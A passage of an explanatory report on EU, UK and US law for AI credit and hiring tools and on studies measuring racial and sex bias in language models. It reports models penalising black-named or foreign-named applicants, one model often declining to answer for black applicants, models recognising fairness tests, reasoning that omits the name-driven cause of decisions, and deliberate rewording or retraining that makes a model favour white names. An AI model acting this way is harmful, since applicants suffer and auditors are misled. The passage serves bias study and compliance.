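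It is harder to tell whether a tool that writes summaries is high-risk. The Commission's closest examples concern public benefits. A tool that only summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must also review the relevant information, but a chatbot that gives the handler legal answers about an individual claim is high-risk. By analogy, a bank could probably use a model to summarise loan files under the exemption if its officers also had to check the documents. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, according to the text of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A summary that describes an applicant's finances as "stretched" may count as profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation.

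The Act divides its duties between the vendor and the firm that uses the system.

| | Vendor | Lender or employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Supply relevant, representative input data, where it controls them |
| Testing | Test against measures chosen in advance | Monitor the system; lenders must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use |
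| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | Assign competent, trained staff with the authority to intervene |
| Records | Keep technical documents for ten years and build in automatic logs | Keep logs for at least six months |

The EU's AI Act requires vendors to take measures to prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no minimum adverse impact ratio. Most private employers don't have to assess effects on fundamental rights, although lenders do.

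A bank that prompts a general-purpose system to assess creditworthiness can become the "provider" and take on the vendor's duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the original vendor must then give the bank documents and access for testing. The vendor does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives vendors a reason to put that in their terms. The bank and its supplier must still agree in writing on what the bank needs to comply.

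### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) classes ethnicity, but not sex or age, as sensitive data, which it generally forbids firms to process. The amended AI Act lets vendors, lenders and employers process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep this permission narrow.

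One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Paired tests use synthetic data, as in the mortgage experiment by Bank of England researchers described in the next section, so a lender may have to explain why such tests are not enough before it uses real applicants' ethnicity. Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as US lenders do, probably doesn't avoid the restriction, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data indirectly revealing sensitive facts also count as sensitive.

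The firm must also not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. This protects applicants' privacy but may leave a later claimant without data to analyse. The permission doesn't require lenders or employers to test for bias.

### When the duties start, and who enforces them

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing late technical standards. The final text, which came into force six days before the old deadline, moved the date for credit and hiring systems to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that legislators postponed the duties without fixing the Act's faults.

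For applicants, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The Act will cover a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. For language models, it is unclear which changes count as significant. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change, but editing a prompt may not be.

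Firms also have little guidance on the duties themselves. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk. Hogan Lovells notes that guidelines on the duties will follow.

National financial supervisors will normally enforce the EU's AI Act against banks for systems directly connected with their financial services. Another national authority will usually oversee a bank's hiring software. If a vendor builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor, but national authorities still supervise a bank that buys the system. Two authorities could therefore investigate the same credit tool.

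### When does a recommendation count as a decision?

The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. A lender needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to make these decisions, and must normally let the applicant contest the result and obtain human intervention.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a rejected loan applicant asked Germany's main credit agency how it had calculated their score. The agency disclosed only general information and said that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. If the agency had won, it could have denied making any decision, and the bank could have said it didn't know how the score worked. Judge Lin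 worried about a similar gap between vendor and employer in *Mobley*.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned a person who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the applicant must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", including which personal data the system used and how. A formula alone is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. If a firm claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the applicant may see.

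A language model's own account of its reasons is unreliable, so a lender could try to meet this standard by rerunning the file several times with changes such as a higher income and reporting how the result changed.

The Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee makes the decision. Applicants can ask a person to explain the assessment, including its logic and risks, and they can give their own view and request a review. The lender must tell rejected applicants about these rights.

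The directive also bars sensitive data and social-network data from the assessment. A bank statement may show payments to a church, a trade union or a clinic, so a lender would probably need to remove those entries before putting the statement in a language model's prompt.

### Britain's general rules

Section 19 of the Equality Act, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, prohibits a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a protected group and the claimant at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm using it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

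Claimants don't have to explain why the disadvantage arises. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that it was enough to show that the test caused the disadvantage. This rule suits claims about language models, whose inner workings neither side may understand. But if a lender didn't intend to discriminate, a court must consider other remedies before awarding damages.

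Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Lenders can now make most solely automated decisions without a special legal ground, as long as they inform applicants and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. These protections apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it, because the ruling came after Brexit.

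The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, enforces the Consumer Duty. Since July 2023, the duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups fare worse than others. It doesn't require equal outcomes. Customers can't sue over a breach, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

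The FCA has chosen to apply such rules to AI instead of writing new ones. In September 2025 it described plans to test AI in live use with two groups of roughly five to ten firms. NatWest, Monzo and Santander joined the first group, according to Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative*. In July 2026 the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, found the existing framework broadly sound but warned of strain as AI acts more independently, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*. The Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' responsibility will not change, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

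A parliamentary committee pressed the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists its main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience. Discrimination is not a separate heading, though worse outcomes for one group would raise the question of whether a firm had met the Duty. The guidance also warns against overreliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI that acts on behalf of a customer or a firm.

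The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, published principles on model risk in 2023. Unlike the 2026 US guidance, they do not exclude generative AI.

### One recommendation under three legal systems

Suppose a language model scores applications for car loans and drafts a recommendation on each. Staff follow its recommendations 97% of the time. The lender approves 46% of applicants from one ethnic minority and 60% of everyone else.

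| Question | EU | Britain | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an applicant challenge the gap without proving intent? | Yes | Yes | Uncertain for car loans since July 2026 |
| Who has to address alternatives? | The lender | The lender | The applicant, under the usual three steps |
| Does it matter how carefully staff review the drafts? | Yes under the GDPR, no under the Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, for the right to contest an automated decision | No, for the duty to give reasons |
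| What explanation is available? | An explanation of the assessment and its logic | Information about the decision, if it was solely automated | The main reasons for refusal |
| Must the lender look for uneven results? | It must monitor the system from December 2027 | It must monitor customers' outcomes | No general duty |

The 97% figure doesn't show whether staff exercise judgment, because officers who read every file carefully would still agree with a good model most of the time. The lender could find out by running a trial that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers correct. If the officers approved nearly all of the wrong recommendations, an EU court would probably extend *SCHUFA* and treat the model's score as the decision, and a British court would have reason to doubt that human involvement was meaningful.

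US applicants who are refused credit have a stronger right to reasons than British ones, because US lenders must give reasons however they reached the decision. British lenders have no equally general duty, but they must tell an applicant if they refused credit because of information from a credit reference agency.

The European applicant has the better claim over the 14-point gap but may struggle to discover that the gap exists. European lenders rarely record ethnicity, and courts in many EU countries order much less disclosure than US courts. The amended AI Act partly remedies this by letting public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises it, where they need it for their work. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* had no such help when Workday withheld its bias tests. But European equality bodies will find few documents to request until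 vendors have to produce them.

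## What have tests of language models in lending found?

In 2024, leading language models recommended worse mortgage terms for applicants when the prompt said they were black. Later tests that signal race only through a name have found no clear gap in approvals. But names still affect what recent models infer from the rest of a loan file, such as whether a deposit came from abroad. Most of this evidence comes from paired tests.

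### Real applications with the race changed

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran the best-known experiment and revised their paper in August 2025. They took 1,000 mortgage applications from 2022 out of the records that US lenders report to the government. The public records omit credit scores, so they gave each application three invented ones: 640 (fair), 715 (roughly average) and 790 (very good). They then labelled each version "Black" or "White", which produced 6,000 prompts. The model had to say whether to approve the loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%. Bowen and colleagues estimated the effect of the label with a regression:

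$$y = \beta_1 \times \text{credit score} + \beta_2 \times \text{black} + \phi_{\text{loan}} + \text{error}$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer and $\phi_{\text{loan}}$ is a separate constant for each original application, so $\beta_2$ measures differences only between versions of the same application.

In an April 2024 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often and charging them interest rates 0.35 points higher. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they reached 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for the rate. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a black borrower about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

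The study became known for a different number. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that black applicants would need credit scores about 120 points higher to have the same approval rate. This figure is a conversion. An extra 61 points (one standard deviation) raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points on average, so a gap of 8.5 points corresponds to

$$\frac{8.5}{4.3} \times 61 \approx 120 \text{ points of credit score}.$$

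The 120-point result is so large partly because GPT-4 Turbo approved about 91% of applications, so credit scores had little effect on approval. Scores also mattered more for black applicants, whose approval rate rose by 6.7 percentage points for every 61 points of score, compared with 1.9 for white applicants. Using the figure for black applicants reduces the result to about 77 points. The August 2025 version of the paper instead emphasizes the average across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which is 52 points for approval and a little over 20 for the interest rate.

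GPT-4 Turbo approved an average of 91% of applicants, with a gap of 8.5 percentage points between white and black applicants, which implies approval rates of about 95% and 87%. The adverse impact ratio is 0.91, above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires, even though the model refused black applicants nearly three times as often as white applicants.

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for black applicants, but the racial gap in approvals varied. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of applications, which left almost no room for a gap. An older version of GPT-4 had no significant approval gap either. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a gap of 9.8 percentage points, and it gave a usable answer for only 74% of black applicants, compared with nearly all white ones. Its responses often included objections to race being in the file. If a lender used such a model, many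 black customers would wait longer than white customers for a decision.

In further tests of GPT-4 Turbo, Hispanic applicants also did worse than white applicants, but the gap was smaller than for black applicants. The model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and suggested interest rates for them that were 0.17 points higher. Men and women had similar results.

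Lenders don't normally put an applicant's race in a prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tried two proxies for race. One was a name that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as black or as white. The other was the applicant's city, which had either the largest or the smallest black share of the population of any city in the state.

| Signal given to GPT-4 Turbo | Gap in approvals (percentage points) | Gap in interest rates (percentage points) |
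|---|---|---|
| Race label | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | 0.3, not statistically significant | 0.06 |

A race label could in principle help a model predict risk. To check this, Bowen, Price and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans with records of the borrowers' real credit scores and repayments (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2026, slides for a January conference). When the prompt did not mention race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 0.30 points higher for black borrowers on average, but differences in credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value explained nearly all of this gap. When the prompt did mention race, a gap of 0.43 points remained after adjusting for the same differences.

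They found no significant difference in how often black and white borrowers fell behind on payments, and concluded that the model's higher rates were unlikely to maximize profit. The sample is small for that conclusion. About 10% of the borrowers fell behind, and the estimated difference between the groups has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### Does it help to tell a model to be unbiased?

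Bowen and colleagues repeated the main experiment with one addition. Before each question, the prompt now said: "You should use no bias in making this decision". GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A more legalistic instruction, to comply with "the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. (No federal statute is called the Fair Lending Act.)

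The short instruction to ignore race had a large effect, but it was tested only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with race labeled in the prompt. Such an instruction may work best when the prompt states race openly. It is unknown whether it also works when a name or city suggests race, and a lender's prompt is likely to contain those signals.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) warn lenders against relying on such instructions. In July 2024, they tested five open models, which anyone can download and inspect: Mistral v0.3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Cohere's Command R and Command R+. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants using statistics from real 2019 applications in one Federal Reserve district, and asked each model what interest rate to offer.

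When given a full financial profile and a race label, all five models set higher interest rates for black applicants on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. Changing the label changed the rate for 17% to 42% of applicants, depending on the model, and the rest got the same rate under both labels. For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite a study of actual mortgages that found a gap of 0.13 points, or about 0.07 after accounting for borrowers' finances. Four of the five models had an average gap larger than 0.07 points.

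They also replaced the race label with a university, either Howard, which is historically black, or Brigham Young, where nearly all students belong to the Mormon church. The gaps shrank to between 0.01 and 0.16 points. The two universities differ in religion as well as race, so the result can't be attributed to race alone.

Small changes to the prompt could reverse a racial gap in interest rates. When the prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race, Command R's rates were almost a point lower for black applicants. With the full profile, they were 0.23 points higher. When Mistral was also given only the score and race, its rates for black applicants were 0.31 points higher if the prompt described it as a white loan officer and 0.37 points lower if the prompt described it as a black one.

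These reversals support the warning, because an instruction that works in one prompt may not work in another. But Cook and Kazinnik do not report testing an instruction that tells the model to be unbiased. They mainly argue that race remains encoded inside the model, so an instruction may hide the bias without removing it. Testing this requires examining the model's internal calculations.

### Equal decisions, with traces of race inside

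Tripathy and Buckmann looked for bias in a model's decisions and in its internal calculations. They wrote 1,500 pairs of the mortgage prompts described in the first section. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, drawn from 15 names typical of black Americans and 15 typical of white Americans. The main model was Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with black names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, approving just the application with the white name in 12 and just the one with the black name in 10. With so few differences, a true gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points against black names is unlikely. Two other open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the names equally.

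The names did leave a trace inside the models. A language model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers, of which Gemma has 48. After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token. This list is its internal representation of the text up to that point, and the next layer works from it. For each pair of prompts, Tripathy and Buckmann took the list at the final token, just before the answer, and subtracted the white-name version from the black-name version. They then averaged the differences over all $N$ pairs:

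$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{black}}_{i,l} - h^{\text{white}}_{i,l}\right),$$

where $h_{i,l}$ is the list for pair $i$ after layer $l$. If the names made no consistent difference, $\mu_l$ would stay close to zero. Instead, its size grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, it was only about 1% as large as the whole representation.

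A trace like this need not affect any decision. To find out whether it could, they used a method called steering, which changes the numbers while the model is running. They added a multiple of the average difference at one layer and let the model finish its calculation:

$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l + \alpha\,\mu_l.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the representation towards that of a black-named applicant, and a negative one towards that of a white-named applicant. The tests used strengths of up to 40, which means adding 40 times the average difference between the names.

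The researchers steered Gemma toward black names on 32 applications it had approved under white names. At the highest strength, steering in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. When they took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, a strength of 10 reversed all 32. But steering toward white names produced hardly any approvals for refused applicants with black names.

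Steering had different effects in the other models. In Qwen, it most affected applications with black names. In Llama, it didn't reliably change decisions, and at the layers where it had the most influence, the model stopped answering coherently. A lender can therefore infer little about one model's internal bias from another's.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough. Their steering results need some caution, because the steering was 10 or 40 times as strong as the effect of a name, and no ordinary application has an effect that large. As a check, they steered with the differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also smaller, so the steering was weaker. Equally strong steering unrelated to race might also have caused refusals, especially in a model that was already refusing 73% of applications.

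Their stronger argument is that changing the model or its instructions can introduce racial bias. They showed that someone could make Gemma favour white names by rewording its instructions without mentioning race, or by retraining a tiny part of it. These attacks were deliberate, but the paper also cites earlier research in which ordinary retraining accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. This is another reason to repeat a fairness test after any change to the model or its instructions.

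Looking inside the model may not show a lender what to fix. Tripathy and Buckmann also used a tool meant to break representations into recognizable concepts, and they found no feature for race. Information about race seems to be spread across many numbers. A lender that uses a closed model through a vendor can't inspect the representations.

Cook and Kazinnik used a form of steering to reduce gaps, and it cut the average difference in interest rates by about a third across their tests. When applications to the larger Llama model included a race label, the difference fell from 0.32 to 0.10 points. They adjusted the applications of only one racial group at a time, and in one example the adjustment brought white applicants' rates into line with black applicants' rates. A lender using this method would have to know each applicant's race and process the two groups differently, which looks like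 disparate treatment.

### The same loan data in another format

A lender that stores applications in a table must turn each row into text before a language model can use it. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the format matters. One format lists fields, such as "sex is female, loan duration is 48 months". Another puts the same facts into a sentence about a 32-year-old woman applying for a loan. The researchers gave ten open models 614 loan records from Ghana, 1,000 from Germany and 1,451 from the United States, and kept a fifth of each set for testing.

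The format changed both accuracy and the gap between men and women. An instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, for instance, became fairer on the US data in some formats and less fair in others. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt generally improved accuracy, but with some formats it created gender gaps of more than ten percentage points on the Ghanaian data. In the default format, no model predicted outcomes as well as logistic regression, a simple statistical method lenders have used for decades.

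The sizes of the gaps are much less reliable than the finding that format matters. Azime and colleagues compared real men with real women instead of changing the sex on one application, so the two groups also differed in other ways. The test sets had only about 120 to 290 people. Among applicants whom the US data classed as creditworthy, the worst language model had a gender gap of 17 percentage points, while random guessing produced a gap of 35 points on the same data.

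A gap of zero can also be misleading. Several models approved or refused nearly everyone, and a model that refuses every applicant has the same approval rate for men and women, so lenders need to look at accuracy and disparity together.

### Names on a bank statement

In the mortgage experiments above, a model decides a case or sets a price. In the MortarBench study, Toles and colleagues tested an earlier step, reading the applicant's bank statement. They added deposits to synthetic statements, naming a person or company as the sender of each, and asked seven models which deposits "could be of foreign origin", with the sender's name as the only clue.

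| Sender's personal name | Deposits labelled foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, written in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in its own script | 92.4% |

Across the five languages, the models labelled 74.0% of the non-English names as foreign when the names were in their usual scripts. US bank statements rarely print Arabic or Chinese characters, so the results for names in Latin letters are a better guide to practice. The models labelled an average of about 50% of those names as foreign, three times the rate for English names. GPT-5.5 labelled no personal name in Latin letters as foreign, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 40% of the English names and at least 90% of the Spanish and French ones as foreign.

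The wording of the question probably inflated these figures, since almost any deposit "could be" foreign. Toles and colleagues tried a stricter method, in which the model rates its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and the software keeps only the fives. This reduced the average gap between English and non-English names from 58 to 33 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 stopped labelling any personal name as foreign.

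The tests found a smaller effect in questions that had nothing to do with foreign money. Gemini 3.1 Pro included a deposit in its answers 23 percentage points more often when it came through an informal transfer system such as hawala, which many migrant workers use, than when it came through a foreign payment app. Claude included deposits from informal transfer systems 7 points less often than those from foreign payment apps.

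None of these mistakes is itself a loan refusal. But if a loan officer asks for more documents whenever the software reports a foreign deposit, an applicant whose sister is called Fatima will face more questions than one whose sister is called Emily. In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish lender similarly demanded extra proof from a customer because of the customer's country of birth.

### Why do the results differ?

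In the most recent test of credit decisions, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 12 consumer credit files under 40 pairs of names to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models approved or refused each file, rated it from 1 to 5, and ranked files against each other. No difference by race or sex was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

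| Study | Models | Signal | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo and seven others | Race label, name or city | Approve and price mortgages | Worse terms for black applicants, with much smaller gaps for names |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Mistral, Llama 3.1, Command R | Race label or university | Price mortgages | Usually higher rates for black applicants |
| Azime and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 2, FinMA | Applicant's recorded sex | Approve loans | Gaps vary with the format |
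| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Name | Approve mortgages | No gap |
| Toles and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and five others | Name of a sender | Find foreign deposits | Large gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three others | Name | Approve, rate and rank credit files | No significant gap |

Newer models may be fairer in approving loans, but the comparison is uncertain because none of these studies gave the same prompts to models from 2024 and 2026, and the tests changed along with the models.

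Results depend a good deal on how a test signals race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with a name, using the same model and applications, the approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3. The tests that found no gap in approvals all used names, so other signals could give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

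Results also depend on the task, because an interest rate can reveal a shift too small to change a yes-or-no decision. The older GPT-4 had no significant approval gap but recommended higher rates for black applicants. Neither Tripathy and Buckmann nor Vohra and Ravikiran asked for interest rates, so their results don't show that newer models price loans equally.

Models can also recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical files side by side under different names, and the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also ranked files equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may simply reflect identical content. To get a useful ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran had to put the names on files of different quality. In those rankings, being listed first helped an applicant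 at least as much as any difference in race or sex.

### How close are these tests to real lending?

Most of the experiments are simpler than anything a bank would probably use. Bowen and colleagues started from real applications, but gave the model about a dozen lines of data and no lending policy. Tripathy and Buckmann's prompts contain a name and five other facts. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with an off-the-shelf model, and Cook and Kazinnik describe their set-up as a worst case.

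These experiments are simple, so they can overstate or understate the gaps in real lending decisions. More financial detail usually reduced the gaps in Cook and Kazinnik's tests, so a full loan file might reduce them further. But a full file also contains many more proxies than a single name, and none of these experiments measures their combined effect.

MortarBench comes closest to testing a deployed system, because its questions come from a working loan assistant and its bank statements follow the statistics of 300 real ones. But Toles and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than the assistant itself, and they did not test how the models' errors affected loan officers' decisions. None of the six studies measures what happened to real applicants after a lender started using a language model. This limits what the studies could prove in court, as a later section discusses.

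## What have tests of language models in hiring found?

The best-known early tests found that language models preferred résumés with names typical of white Americans. Most models released since 2024 treat black and white names about equally or slightly favour black names. These results come mainly from short, artificial prompts about US jobs and can change when the prompt contains more detail or the job is in another country.

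Experiments on human recruiters provide a baseline for tests of language models. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, fictitious applicants with white names received 50% more callbacks than identical applicants with black names. A 2022 experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

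### Early results

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. These are relatives of chat models that turn a document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar lists. The researchers added 120 different names to 554 real résumés and measured how close each résumé's list, $a$, was to the list for a job description, $b$:

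$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Wilson and Caliskan counted the résumés closest to the job description as selected. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests, and women's names in 11.1%. The 85.1% is a share of tests, not of applicants, so it doesn't show how large the preference was. Names that are common in the training text may also have an advantage for that reason alone. Changing how names were matched for frequency could reverse which race most of the tests favoured.

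Bloomberg journalists tested chat models in the same year. According to Wilson and Caliskan, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked black women first for software engineering jobs in only 11% of tests. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarizes a later study of more than 360,000 résumés, which found that models including GPT-4o scored black men lower but black women higher. The early evidence was also mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models favoured women and minorities.

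### Fourteen models, the same résumés

These studies used different models, résumés and questions, so they can't show whether models changed over time. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models from 2023 to 2026 the same task. They took 6,006 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of fictional candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically black name and the other a typically white one. The model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

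Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, said yes to just the white name in 953 pairs and to just the black name in 443. The gap is therefore

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = \frac{510}{24{,}024} \approx 2.12\%.$$

McNemar's test checks whether those 1,396 pairs split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186.$$

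If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in twenty, so chance can't plausibly explain a value of 186. The test assumes the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each job posting. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole postings as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

The table shows seven of the 14 models. The numbers are gaps in callback rates, in percentage points.

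| Model | Released | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | Favours white names by 2.12 | Favours men by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No significant gap | Favours women by 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Favours black names by 0.61 | Favours women by 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Favours black names by 3.01 | Favours women by 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Favours black names by 1.04 | Favours women by 2.12 |
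| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Favours black names by 1.60 | Favours women by 0.67 |

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues tested 12 of the later models for sex bias, and ten favoured women.

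Percentage points are a poor basis for comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with human employers, because it said yes to 91% of candidates. The researchers point out that its gap is larger than the 1.6 points in the 2022 experiment with human employers, but its adverse impact ratio is about 0.98, compared with about 0.67 for the employers in Boston and Chicago, who called back very few people. By this measure, the worst result in the audit is Claude 3 Haiku's treatment of men. It said yes to about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

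Names can affect individual candidates even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, favored the white name in 1,382 pairs and the black name in 1,421. These counts nearly cancel out, but the two candidates got different answers in 12% of pairs. Some of those differences may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero.

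The apparent reversal since 2023 rests on a single older model. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training methods caused it, but they did not test this. Their set-up was also far from real screening. The models were given the employer, job title, place and date, but no job description, and had to answer in one word. GPT-5.4-mini ran with its reasoning switched off, and several of the models tested were the small or mid-sized versions of their families. GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

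Vohra and Ravikiran's test of five current models supports the finding that black names no longer face a clear penalty. In hiring, the callback gap was 0.2 points and not statistically significant. They also had models rank four candidates at a time. In these rankings, a larger follow-up ruled out an average penalty for black names of more than about a twentieth of a place.

### Why favouring a minority group is also a legal problem

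Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes. The Supreme Court confirmed in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976) that it covers white workers, and white firefighters later won *Ricci*, the New Haven case. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously held that courts may not demand more evidence from a plaintiff who belongs to a majority group.

If an employer screens applicants with Llama-3.1-8B and the model rejects a white applicant whom it would have accepted under a black name, that applicant has the same argument as a black applicant rejected by GPT-3.5-turbo. Both would have the same difficulty proving intent if nobody told the model to consider race. The four-fifths rule also covers white applicants, since the 1978 Guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. An employer therefore can't assume that a gap in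 favour of black applicants is legally safe.

Age is an exception. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the ADEA does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones.

### When the prompt looks more like a real job

In one of the lending experiments, a short instruction to be unbiased removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions can fail when a prompt describes a real employer. They put different names on 111 real résumés from IT workers and included one of four warnings against discrimination in every prompt. With an otherwise plain prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in the four open models they tested.

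The researchers then added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the page's praise of diversity, so that language does not seem to explain them.

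The gap disappeared when the three commercial models reasoned before answering, but it came back when models were prompted to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model for that second test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

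Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal representations. They found the direction, $u$, that best separates black from white names, or men's from women's. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint, $b$, along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u,$$

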